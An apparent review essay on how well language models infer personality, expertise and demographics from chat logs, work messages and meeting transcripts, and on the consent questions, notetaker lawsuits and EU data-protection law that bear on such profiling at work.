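Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, used people's existing ChatGPT histories instead of conversations staged for a study. They collected 62,090 chats from 668 people and trained RoBERTa, a small and fairly old language model, to sort people into three levels on each trait. It beat random guessing in several cases but not all. Their main example was extraversion, where accuracy was 44% better than the baseline in chats about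 relationships and personal reflection. That is a relative gain, so if the baseline were one in three, accuracy would be about 48%.

Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that accuracy reached 61% at best. Agreeableness and emotional stability were the easiest traits to predict, and conscientiousness was difficult. An accuracy of 61% is nearly twice the rate expected from guessing at random among three levels, but a program that always answered "middle" could do about as well on a trait where most participants were in the middle level.

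According to Desmarais, the researchers consider the risk to any one person quite small but see major risks at large scale, such as manipulation campaigns. The last column of the table shows how both can be true. At a correlation of 0.2, someone sending propaganda to the people inferred to be the most anxious tenth of a population would reach 17 who really are in that tenth per hundred messages, compared with 10 if they chose recipients at random. The other 83 messages cost almost nothing to send. An employer deciding about Priya has only one case, and a wrong inference matters a great deal.

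The strongest evidence in favour of these inferences comes from people talking freely about their lives. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial models score the personalities of people who said whatever came to mind or kept daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as other people's ratings usually do. Averaging the models' scores gave the best agreement, and the scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

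The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* reports a sample of more than 160 people. It claims that the AI scores often matched self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did, but lists the lack of a test against friends and family among the study's limits. The researchers probably compared their results with agreement levels from earlier studies. A video diary is also very different from a project channel, because people talk about their moods and worries in a diary but mostly about work in a channel.

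Interviews produced much weaker results when researchers simply prompted a model to score them. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a fuller version of the 555-interview study, reports results from four models for the 518 people who had completed the questionnaire. No correlation exceeded 0.27 and no kappa exceeded 0.11. The models gave too many moderate and high scores and too few low ones. Asking them to reason step by step before scoring didn't consistently improve accuracy. On three traits, Meta's model was never more than one category away from the right answer, but always answering "moderate" would do as well because there were only three categories (low, moderate and high).

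The researchers stripped punctuation and very common words from the interviews before giving them to the models, which may have removed some evidence of how people talk. In the earlier preprint, Zhu and colleagues tested how much text a model needed. With only the first 100 words of an interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 words, the highest correlation was 0.22. Full transcripts averaged nearly 3,000 words but did not raise the correlations further.

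Inferences from years of social media posts aren't much more accurate. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* reports correlations from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness, based on two years of Facebook activity. These were the highest figures the researchers obtained, after averaging results across two models and both years and correcting for errors in the questionnaire.

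Training a model on the task can make its inferences much more accurate. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on data from 80% of the same 518 people, using their questionnaire scores as the right answers. On the remaining 20%, the better of two training runs reached correlations of 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness. Prompting GPT-5 mini, a newer model, still gave weak and inconsistent results. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* describes the same pattern in answers to open-ended questions, where models that were only prompted did worst and more customised ones did better.

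A correlation of 0.718 would put about three in four people on the correct side of the median, but the result may not hold in a workplace. The 518 people came from five earlier studies of very different groups: firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injuries or traumatic events, first-year students and other adults. The interview questions also varied by group. If average conscientiousness differed between groups, much of the correlation could have come from the model detecting which group a person belonged to. Ruling this out would require correlations within each group. Results for extraversion also differed between two training runs with identical settings. An employer copying the method would need honest questionnaire answers from several hundred staff.

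### Meetings, Slack and LinkedIn

*From Tasks to Traits* (2026) comes closest to a test on meeting transcripts. Its 363 participants held short online group discussions like those employers run in assessment centres, where assessors observe candidates doing simulated work tasks. One program transcribed the recordings, another identified the speakers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash inferred the traits. An AI notetaker that sends its transcripts to a language model would work in much the same way.

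The correlations with test scores were 0.20 for openness and intelligence, 0.12 to 0.16 for narcissism, extraversion and agreeableness, and 0.07 to 0.11 for emotional stability and conscientiousness. Conscientiousness, probably the trait an employer would most like to know about, was the only one the model did not predict better than chance.

Eight trained raters judged the same traits from 100 of the discussions, and on most traits the model's scores were closer to the tests than theirs. A brief discussion may not contain much evidence about personality. The researchers expect richer material to give better results, which is plausible, although ASPECT had 90 days of such material and was still weak at telling people apart.

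Watanabe and Ishimaru studied how well models infer expertise from real work chats, using 27,188 Slack messages from 43 people at one company over seven and a half years. Seven models listed the technical terms in each person's messages and judged whether the person knew them. Then 27 of the 43 people rated their own knowledge of those terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' judgements.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate, with an average error of 21.13 points and half of its estimates within 15 points. The two Claude models were off by about 27 and 28 points on average, and the three GPT models by about 33. The researchers give no chance baseline. By the same rough estimate as for ASPECT, answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points, and only the two Gemini models did better than that.

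Two features of the design make the errors hard to interpret. The lowest level in the prompt, "unknown", meant insufficient evidence, so an expert who mentioned Python only in passing could get the same score as a beginner. As with Microsoft's People Skills, skills that the system missed did not count as errors.

The 27 participants had written between 3 and 10,819 messages each. Errors were large for those with very few messages, but people with thousands were no easier to assess than people with a moderate number. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest this is because many Slack messages are acknowledgements, small talk and scheduling, and because people know things they rarely write about at work.

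Today's models are considerably stronger than any of the seven, but it isn't clear how much that would help. GPT-5 was barely more accurate than GPT-4o, and the smaller Gemini and Claude models did better than the larger ones. A stronger model also can't find information that isn't in the messages, such as Priya's ability to speak Portuguese if she has never mentioned it.

LinkedIn profiles are less like work conversation, since people write them to impress employers, but recruiters are a likely market for this kind of inference. For *In the Blink of an AI*, Tobias Härtel gave each of 406 profiles to Microsoft Copilot twice and compared its inferences with the owners' test scores. The correlations were 0.24 for intelligence and 0.20 for openness and extraversion. Inferences about less visible traits showed no reliable relation to the test scores and were often inconsistent between the two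 rounds, with correlations as low as 0.31.

Copilot also tended to be too positive, used only a narrow part of the scale and had trouble distinguishing between traits. Its inferences disadvantaged some demographic groups. But people are not much better at reading these profiles. *Personality perception based on LinkedIn profiles* reports correlations of 0.24 to 0.29 for human raters judging extraversion and self-presentation.

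The bias towards positive scores is not universal. In the chatbot experiment by Peters and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to score people too low on all five traits. An employer therefore couldn't correct a profile by taking half a point off every score unless it had tested that model on that kind of text.

### Anonymised logs

Removing names from an archive does not stop a model from inferring things about the people in it. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this on the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After removing messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, they had Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable Meta model, infer each person's age bracket, gender and country from the rest.

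The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, well above the baselines. Most of the evidence for gender and country was in the first 5% of a person's history, so sharing only a small sample of someone's messages would do little to hide either.

The country result may be less impressive than it looks. The paper's introduction describes removing named entities such as places and organisations, but its methods section applies that step only to a separate count of how often people disclose things. If place names stayed in the messages, the model could have taken the country directly from them. Many Brazilians presumably also write to ChatGPT in Portuguese, which would hint at their country. Neither point explains the gender result.

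Overall scores also hide differences in accuracy between groups. The model misidentified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify the age of anyone 45 or over. It got the country wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the US or Britain. When Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's explanations, they found that it relied on four stereotypes, associating technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and current interests with young people. The model could therefore identify a Pakistani woman who asks for help with her code in good English as an American man.

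An anonymised work archive would probably reveal more than these logs did, because it also contains other people's words. A colleague who writes "she'll send it tomorrow" reveals Priya's gender without using her name. Anyone on the team could also recognise the person who isn't free on Thursday mornings until March. Removing names is therefore fairly weak protection when companies share or sell archives.

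### When a profile is wrong

Low accuracy protects people to some extent. If a profile places Priya in the more anxious half of the staff, and such profiles are right 56% of the time, a reader learns almost nothing about her from it. An employer who understood that figure would have little reason to want the profile.

This protection may not extend to circumstances, such as Priya's medical treatment or her job search, because the figures for personality traits don't measure how often a model would be right about those. One clear message could establish either of them, but not whether someone is conscientious. The protection may also be temporary, since an employer who keeps the messages can run a better model on them in five years.

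A false profile can also do harm, even though it reveals no secret. Suppose a manager is choosing someone to present to a difficult client. Priya's profile wrongly describes her as low in emotional stability because she checked the figures three times and wanted to check them again, so the manager gives the presentation to Tom. Priya may never learn why she wasn't chosen.

The manager might well believe the profile. In the guided-chat study by Matšenas and colleagues, participants rated their AI profile and their questionnaire results at about 4 out of 5 each for accuracy, even though the two methods gave significantly different scores for agreeableness and extraversion. The study had 33 participants, so it could easily have missed a small preference for one or the other. Still, if people can't readily tell which of two descriptions of themselves is better, their manager probably can't either.

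Repeating the analysis would not expose the mistake either. When Zhu and colleagues had a model score the same interviews three times, its conscientiousness scores agreed perfectly across runs, but no model's conscientiousness scores correlated above 0.25 with people's own scores. A manager who repeated the analysis as a check would probably trust the profile more because the results matched.

A reasonable reply to all this is that managers already misjudge people without AI. The trained raters in *From Tasks to Traits* did no better than the model. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, about a chatbot that conducts job interviews, reports some evidence that language-model scores help predict work outcomes beyond what people's own questionnaire answers predict. For a job applicant nobody has met, a model's guess may be no worse than an interviewer's first impression.

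That reply is weaker for someone like Priya, whose manager has worked with her and has better evidence than the profile provides. It also leaves out scale, since a model that underrates careful people affects every team that uses it, not just one manager's team. The errors may also harm some groups more than others. *From Tasks to Traits* found that its model's scores would put one gender at a disadvantage in selection, and judged them insufficient for selecting people on their own. Härtel warns of unfair treatment of applicants. Peters and colleagues, however, found only small differences in accuracy between demographic groups, though they call that finding preliminary because their groups were small.

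More accurate models would still be a problem, because they would replace false descriptions with true ones that people never chose to disclose. Suppose a model sorts employees into a more anxious half and a less anxious half. If its scores have a correlation of 0.2 with employees' actual anxiety, it puts 44 in every hundred in the wrong half. At 0.7 it misplaces only 25, but the employer then has a fairly good idea of who is anxious.

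A false trait is also harder to disprove than a false fact. If the profile leaves out a programming tool that Priya knows, she can show her manager something she built with it. If it describes her as emotionally unstable, her best evidence is probably a personality questionnaire, and her manager may doubt that she answered it candidly with her reputation at stake.

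## Who has to consent

Since a profile can harm someone whether it is right or wrong, it matters who agreed to it. When people profile themselves, the answer looks easy:

1. These are my messages.
2. I may analyse what is mine.
3. So I need only my own consent.

Priya could use this argument to justify exporting ninety days of chats and meeting transcripts, but the first premise is only partly true, and the second is less obvious than it sounds. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that nobody else should have a say in what she does with the messages.

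### Whose messages they are

When Priya says "my messages", she could mean the ones she wrote, the ones she can open or the ones she owns. An export contains the ones she can open. Tom wrote two of the five messages in the thread about the client figures, and in a channel with ten members who post equally often, other people would have written nine tenths of what she exported.

Ownership doesn't help her much either. Employers often claim ownership of records made on their systems, and being able to open a record at work doesn't make it hers to copy. She can probably open client contracts too, and few people would say she may feed them to any AI model she likes. But the employer's ownership can't settle who has to consent. If it did, the employer could consent on Priya's behalf to a profile of her.

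The exports used in the ASPECT study contained the words of people who were not in the study, although Shang and colleagues describe the exports as a convenient way for participants to retrieve "their own data". The model used some of these other people's words as evidence, since its excerpts were short exchanges. If each of the 20 participants had talked to 50 colleagues in ninety days, with no overlap, the study would have processed the words of 1,000 other people.

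The paper reports that the organisation's research ethics board approved the protocol, and that participants joined through internal email lists and group channels and received $100 each. Its main text doesn't mention whether anyone asked the colleagues, told them about the study or offered to leave their words out. Someone may have done so, and the board may have considered the question and judged the risk to be low. The researchers argue that work conversations are less intimate than those with family and friends. They also say that participants trusted the study because their data stayed within "enterprise boundaries". A colleague who has joked about the boss might find that less reassuring, because the boss is probably inside those boundaries.

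### Agreeing to a conversation

The second premise, that I may analyse what is mine, sounds right for a diary but less clearly right for things that also contain information about other people. If Priya takes a DNA test, the saliva is hers, but the result also reveals something about her brother. Similarly, "Priya relies on Tom for reassurance" is a statement about both of them.

In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants were especially protective of inferences about their relationships. On a five-point scale, their average comfort with the chatbot's company using such inferences was 3.11, compared with 4.17 for inferences about their interests. The researchers did not ask the other people in those relationships how comfortable they were.

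When Tom wrote to Priya, he presumably accepted that she would read his message, remember it and perhaps repeat it to someone who needed to know. He probably didn't agree to let a model use it as evidence of how she copes with stress. Participants in the study drew this distinction even about their own words. One had used ChatGPT to brainstorm for a class called "acting for business" and didn't think this showed an interest in acting. Another had pasted in a job description, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about them. If people object when a system they chose uses their words for a different purpose, Tom has at least as much reason to object, since he never chose the system.

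The same gap appears with recordings. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound AI. A notice said that the call "will be recorded", but she argues that it did not disclose that an outside AI company would receive the conversation and use it for its own purposes.

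Suppose Priya wants a profile of herself only and instructs the model to ignore everyone else. She still has to include whole threads, because her own messages often make no sense without the ones they answer. "Fine, do it your way", for example, could be cheerful agreement or the end of a long argument. Suppose also that her export contains sixty other people, each with an independent 95% chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so a rule of unanimous consent would usually block a project that nearly everyone was happy with.

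An opt-out would be more practical. If Priya removed the messages of anyone who objected, she would lose those of about three people on average. She would also lose some context and have to tell all sixty people what she was planning.

### What people accept about themselves

Even Priya's own consent is more complicated than a single yes. A May 2026 study by Monteiro and colleagues gives some idea of what people would agree to. Its 18 participants lived in the US and were aged 18 to 54, and 15 used language models daily. Software drew inferences about each participant from their exported ChatGPT history and sorted them into six categories. In each category, participants chose one inference that stood out to them, and the software added the most sensitive of the rest. Participants rated these inferences, usually twelve per person.

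Participants' average comfort with the inferences was 3.97 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 participants rated at least one inference 2 or lower. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences averaged 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising and 4.82 for the 82 that were least intrusive and least surprising. One participant, whom the system described as possibly socially isolated, didn't say the description was wrong, but she hadn't expected the system to infer this from her earlier conversations.

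Participants did not always find accurate inferences acceptable. They considered 166 of the 215 inferences accurate, but thought 23 of those were not useful for the system to know. They were uncomfortable with 15 accurate inferences and 22 inaccurate ones, so they had reason to want both secrecy and corrections.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and why. It averaged 3.75 when the chatbot's company would use the inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it to choose ads, and 2.34 when outside tools would use it to act on the user's behalf. One participant said they had chosen to give up some privacy in return for help with emails. Each recipient was paired with a different use, so the averages don't separate the effect of the recipient from the effect of the use.

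Participants wanted to correct or withdraw wrong inferences, and to keep some accurate ones while restricting who could use them. They wanted inferences from a temporary task to expire, and some wanted to approve any sharing with third parties. They also used the messages behind an inference to decide what to do about it. The researchers therefore suggest separate controls for when a system draws, keeps and shares an inference. These controls fit participants' preferences better than one checkbox at the start, but they take more effort, and a work archive could produce hundreds of inferences to review.

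The participants were few, familiar with AI, and willing to let software analyse their chat history. The general public may well be less comfortable. These controls also help only the person who sees the profile. Priya could correct an inference about how she and Tom get along, but Tom wouldn't know the inference existed.

### Consent without foresight

Priya can't give informed consent to a profile if she has no idea what it might reveal. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 240 US adults to test how well people foresee such inferences. Each participant read four short texts and rated how likely a language model was to be able to infer each of eight attributes, such as the writer's age, occupation or relationship status. Each text gave away one of the eight attributes.

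On average, participants identified 48% of the attributes that a model could infer. Random guessing would have identified 40%, because two of the five options on the scale counted as a yes. 8% of participants got all four attributes right, and 14% missed all four. Participants did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

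Wang and colleagues also calculated a weighted score, giving half the credit for recognising the attribute a model could infer and half for ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58, which the researchers compare with 0.40 for random answers. But someone who answered "unlikely" to everything would have scored 0.50, so participants were worse at predicting what a model could infer than that comparison suggests.

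The participants then learned the answer and tried to rewrite each text to hide it. Their rewrites worked 28% of the time, and ChatGPT's worked 50%. One text said that people respected the writer more for driving them around, so a model could infer that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which left the clue in place, while ChatGPT removed the mention of driving.

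The researchers examined 124 of the rewrites to see which strategies worked. They had picked similar numbers of successes and failures, so the percentages are useful only for comparing strategies. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy but succeeded only 37% of the time, while replacing a detail with something more general succeeded 67% of the time. Making the text ambiguous succeeded most often, at 71%, but only 14 rewrites used that strategy.

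The texts came from a synthetic dataset of online comments, so participants were not judging their own writing. Priya might spot clues to her own secrets faster than a stranger would. But the participants knew that each text might reveal something, and they had only a few sentences to check. Priya would have to foresee what a model could conclude by combining months of messages, including Tom's, and she can't rewrite messages she has already sent.

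She could instead run the profile first and decide afterwards which inferences to keep. This is a better form of consent because she would know what she was agreeing to, but it comes too late to stop her from learning something she didn't want to know. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues was upset by an inference about how she had persevered through caregiving and intensive coursework, because it brought back memories of that time. If an outside company runs the model, it will also have received the messages before she chooses what to keep.

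### When a manager asks

Suppose Priya's manager invites everyone on the team to profile themselves and share the results so that they can work together better. Taking part is optional, and each person sees their profile before deciding. Even with these safeguards, a manager's invitation is hard to refuse, and European data protection law treats consent that employees give to employers as doubtful.

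Even if the manager never pressed anyone, other employees' decisions to share their profiles could also expose someone who refused. For example, suppose five employees' profiles score them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for emotional stability. Each knows their own score, and the manager assumes that anyone who hasn't shared has the average score of those who haven't. At first that average is 3, so the employees with 4 and 5 look better if they share. The average of the remaining three is then 2, so the employee with 3 shares as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the employee with 2 shares. The manager can then work out the last employee's score, even though that employee never agreed to share it.

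On a real team, some people would refuse on principle, and a manager who knew how inaccurate these scores are might not draw any conclusions. Still, the example shows how four people's free choices can take away the fifth person's privacy. A manager could avoid this by never collecting the profiles and letting people tell each other whatever they find useful, such as a preference for written questions over phone calls.

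### How notetakers ask, and whom

Meetings raise the same questions as soon as they are recorded, before there is an archive to analyse. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), a proposed class action filed in a federal court in California, Justin Brewer alleges that Otter's notetaking bot joins Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams calls as a participant and sends the conversation to the company's servers in real time. According to his complaint, the bot asks only the host for permission if the host has no Otter account. If the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting software, the complaint says, the bot may join without asking anyone.

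According to Brewer, Otter can email participants before a meeting, but this setting is off by default, and only the host can disable the bot during the call. Read.ai, a competitor, lets any participant stop the recording. In its privacy policy, Otter asks account holders to make sure they have the necessary permissions from co-workers and others. Brewer had no account when someone used the bot in a Zoom meeting he attended in February 2025. He says he had no reason to suspect that Otter itself, as opposed to the account holder, would obtain and keep what he said or use it to train its models.

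Other notetakers are harder to notice. Granola sends no bot and captures sound from the user's microphone and speakers. Bleicher and Landis report that the plaintiff in a July 2026 lawsuit, *Chamberlain v. Granola*, accuses the company of marketing this invisibility as a feature. Granola offers notices, such as a message in the meeting chat, but the customer has to switch them on. On some plans it also uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, and participants without an account can't opt out. PYMNTS's *Your AI Notetaker Would Like a Word* (2026) points out that the personal recorders some people bring don't appear on any participant list.

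Many notetakers also create voiceprints, which identify people by their voices. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) reports that plaintiffs suing Otter accuse it of using voiceprints to recognise speakers from one meeting to the next. Recognising speakers this way lets a company collect everything a person says across many calls, even if that person never opened an account. Voiceprints could also prevent the mistake ASPECT made when it credited a meeting's host with other people's comments, so profiling Priya more accurately might require a voiceprint of Tom.

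Illinois's biometric privacy law requires notice, written consent and a retention policy for voiceprints. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* describes how Katelin Cruz sued another notetaker, Fireflies.AI, under this law after it recorded her voice at a nonprofit group's meeting.

### Where the lawsuits stand

US federal law generally allows someone to intercept a conversation if one party to it consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). An Otter customer's consent might therefore be enough, but Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* explains that the plaintiffs suing Otter rely on that exception. California's privacy law is stricter and requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

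Otter's main defence was that it only provides a service to the account holder or host. A party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it, even by using a tape recorder. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) explains that Californian cases have split over how far this reasoning extends to software companies. Some courts ask whether the company is an extension of a party, like the tape recorder. Others treat the company as a third party if it is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes.

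On August 13, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims against Otter to go ahead. These fall under the federal wiretap law, California's privacy law and the Illinois biometric law, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but let the plaintiffs amend them. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) adds that several plaintiffs had not shown they could reasonably expect privacy in their meetings.

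According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the plaintiffs could argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper because they plausibly alleged that it kept data from the conversations and used it to develop its own models. The ruling only lets the case continue, and the plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations. The ruling is also a bad sign for Granola. Before it was issued, Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* observed that Granola was in a weaker position than Otter on notice, since Otter at least sends a visible bot.

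Companies have won some of these cases. Holland & Knight (2026) report that in January a federal court in Illinois dismissed a federal wiretap claim against the call platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental. In July, a California court dismissed *Thele v. Google*, about Google's use of its Gemini model in Gmail, Chat and Meet. Bleicher and Landis explain that the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed, or any concrete harm. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. Tom would face a similar difficulty if he only suspected that someone had run his messages through a model.

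Having an account can also affect a privacy claim, and Brewer never signed up to Otter. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a judge threw out a Facebook user's claim because the user had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he signed up.

The wiretap claims in these lawsuits mostly concern capturing conversations as they happen. None of the plaintiffs is suing a colleague who analysed old messages to learn about themselves. Even a final victory over Otter would therefore do little to settle whether Priya needs Tom's permission to analyse a thread she already has.

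### Ordinary note-taking

People already write down what their colleagues say, reread old threads and form opinions of each other without asking permission. If Priya needed consent from everyone whose words she analysed, she couldn't keep minutes or a diary, or ask a friend what her boss meant by an email. This is a good objection to requiring everyone's consent, but it doesn't show that a model's reading is the same as hers.

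One difference is that a notebook doesn't send Tom's words to a company. The courts distinguish a tape recorder from a company that can use the conversation for itself, and people seem to care about that difference outside court too. A model that ran entirely on Priya's laptop would be closer to the tape recorder.

ASPECT is also more thorough than Priya. Her notes contain what seemed important at the time, and she forgets most of the rest, while ASPECT searched ninety days of conversation once for each of 23 facets. Priya could in principle do the same by hand, but it would take her weeks, and Tom writes casually to her partly because nobody would bother. A model removes that protection, and it could search the same messages for evidence about Tom if the prompt named him instead.

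These differences don't give Tom a veto over a profile that describes only Priya and only she sees. It would be odd if she needed his permission to find out that she interrupts people. He has a stronger claim if the company running the model keeps the thread, if the profile quotes or describes him, or if Priya shares the profile. In those cases she should at least tell him beforehand and leave his words out if he asks.

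Recording a meeting calls for more than that, because people who know they are being recorded can still decide what to say. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the most polite approach would be to ask everyone before a sensitive meeting. But if Priya asks Tom about a thread from last month, it is too late for him to choose his words.

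Tom probably wouldn't mind if Priya's notebook mentioned that he had hoped her week would be easier than the last one. But he might mind a lot if her profile quoted his message as evidence of a health problem and she then shared the profile with their manager.

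## Legal limits on profiling at work

An employer may not need to ask an employee for a personal profile, because it already has the messages from which one can be inferred. Whether it may legally run a model over them depends on where the employee works. European law regulates the profile, while US federal law mostly regulates access to the messages, which employers usually have. California has added rules on inferences and on some decisions employers base on them.

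### What counts as profiling

Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health, interests, reliability or behaviour. A manager who rereads Priya's thread and decides that she is anxious isn't profiling her under this definition, because the evaluation isn't automated. A count of her late-evening messages probably isn't profiling either, but software that infers from that count that she is overworked is profiling her, whether or not the inference is correct.

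The GDPR allows profiling, but an employer needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, as it does for any use of personal data. Consent, the best known, must be freely given, and people can withdraw it at any time. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines that employees can rarely refuse their employer without fearing the consequences, so most processing at work can't rely on consent. In its example of valid consent, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and staff who would rather not appear can sit at equivalent desks elsewhere. An employee who refuses a profile has no comparable alternative when the other candidates for a promotion have accepted one.

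An employer doesn't need the profile to perform its contract with Priya, because it can pay her and give her work without knowing how talkative she is. That leaves most private employers with "legitimate interests" as a legal basis, which public authorities can't use for their official tasks. The employer must have a lawful interest and need the profile to pursue it, and Priya's own interests must not outweigh the employer's.

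Choosing good team leaders is a lawful interest. It is harder for the employer to show that profiling is necessary when the scores are as weak as those in most of the studies and it could ask the candidates' colleagues instead. A more accurate model would make necessity easier to argue, but it would also reveal more about Priya, which would count against the employer when its interests are weighed against hers.

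The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank, which used AI to detect emotions in voices, to stop analysing emotions. The authority also required a separate balancing of interests for employees, because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable. It treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, so it ruled against the bank without applying the stricter rules for sensitive data.

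The employer must also tell staff about the profiling and assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high. Member states can add their own employment rules under Article 88. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

### Health and beliefs that nobody stated

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include data about health, religious and political beliefs, trade union membership and sexual orientation. It prohibits processing this data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and the list does not include legitimate interests.

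Priya never said that she was ill, but the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly ruled that Article 9 of the GDPR can cover information disclosed indirectly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, officials had to publish declarations of interests that named their partners. The Court held that Article 9 covered a partner's name because someone could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines was health data about the customer, even though they might have been buying for someone else.

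In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is wrong and even if the company wasn't looking for it. If a profile records that Priya "has a health condition", the employer therefore can't defend itself by showing that the inference was wrong and that she spent her Thursday mornings at a training course.

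It is less clear when the messages themselves become special-category data. "I'm not free on Thursday mornings until March" could mean many things, and if every possible clue counted, an ordinary calendar would be sensitive. But the Court also held in the Meta case that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Ninety days of a team's chats will almost certainly include a message about someone's migraine or operation. An employer that feeds the whole archive to a model would then need an Article 9 exception, and none fits a style profile well. Explicit consent has the same weakness as ordinary consent at work, and the employment law exception covers employers' existing legal duties and rights, such as managing sick pay.

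Personality traits are mostly outside these categories. "Low in emotional stability" describes temperament within the normal range, while "shows signs of an anxiety disorder" is health data. A model can easily write both kinds of statement in the same paragraph. Priya's supposed job search isn't in a special category either, although she would probably mind her manager knowing about it more than much of the information that is.

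### When people profile themselves

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts "purely personal or household activity". If Priya's profile of herself qualifies, she needs no legal basis under the GDPR and doesn't have to notify Tom. Otherwise, she is a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and has many of the same duties as a company.

Her best argument is that the exemption depends on the activity, not on where the data came from, so it would cover a private diary about the office. She wants to understand herself, nobody else will see the result, and the GDPR's introduction lists correspondence among the activities it exempts. It would also be strange if she had to send privacy notices to sixty people to find out how often she interrupts.

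But the same introduction limits the exemption to activities with no connection to a professional or commercial activity, and Priya has these messages only because of her job. The Court of Justice has also read the exemption narrowly. In its first major case, in 2003, a Swedish church volunteer named Bodil Lindqvist had written about her parish colleagues on a web page and mentioned that one had injured her foot. The Court held that publishing this to the whole internet was not a household activity, and that the foot injury was health data. In the 2014 *Ryneš* case, a Czech man had put up a camera to protect his home after attacks on it. The Court denied him the exemption because the camera also filmed the street, even though his purpose was entirely domestic.

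*Ryneš* is the most difficult case for Priya because her export, like the camera in that case, reaches beyond her private life. But the camera recorded strangers who had no dealings with its owner, while Tom wrote to Priya and knew she would have his message. This argument works well for their direct messages but less well for a channel where she rarely took part.

The Court hasn't decided a case like hers. She probably has a good claim to the exemption if she analyses her own conversations on her own laptop, out of curiosity, and keeps the result to herself. Her claim is much weaker if she uses the profile to have an assistant draft her work messages, since that is part of her job. She would almost certainly lose the exemption if she circulated the profile at work.

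Without the exemption, Priya could still rely on legitimate interests for most of the archive, since her interest in learning about herself seems stronger than an employer's interest in profiling her. A colleague's message about a hospital appointment would be harder to justify using, because Article 9 restricts the use of health data. With the exemption, she would still be bound by her employer's confidentiality rules, and any company that ran the model for her would still have duties under the GDPR. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities.

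### Bărbulescu and the reading of messages

Profiling messages requires a person or software to read them. The leading European case on employers reading workers' messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. The court is separate from the EU, and its rulings cover the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, including the UK.

Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in Bucharest. His employer had him open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers, and company rules banned personal use of office computers. The company recorded his messages for about a week in July 2007. When his managers confronted him, he said he had used the account only for work. They then produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them about his health and sex life. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld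 the dismissal.

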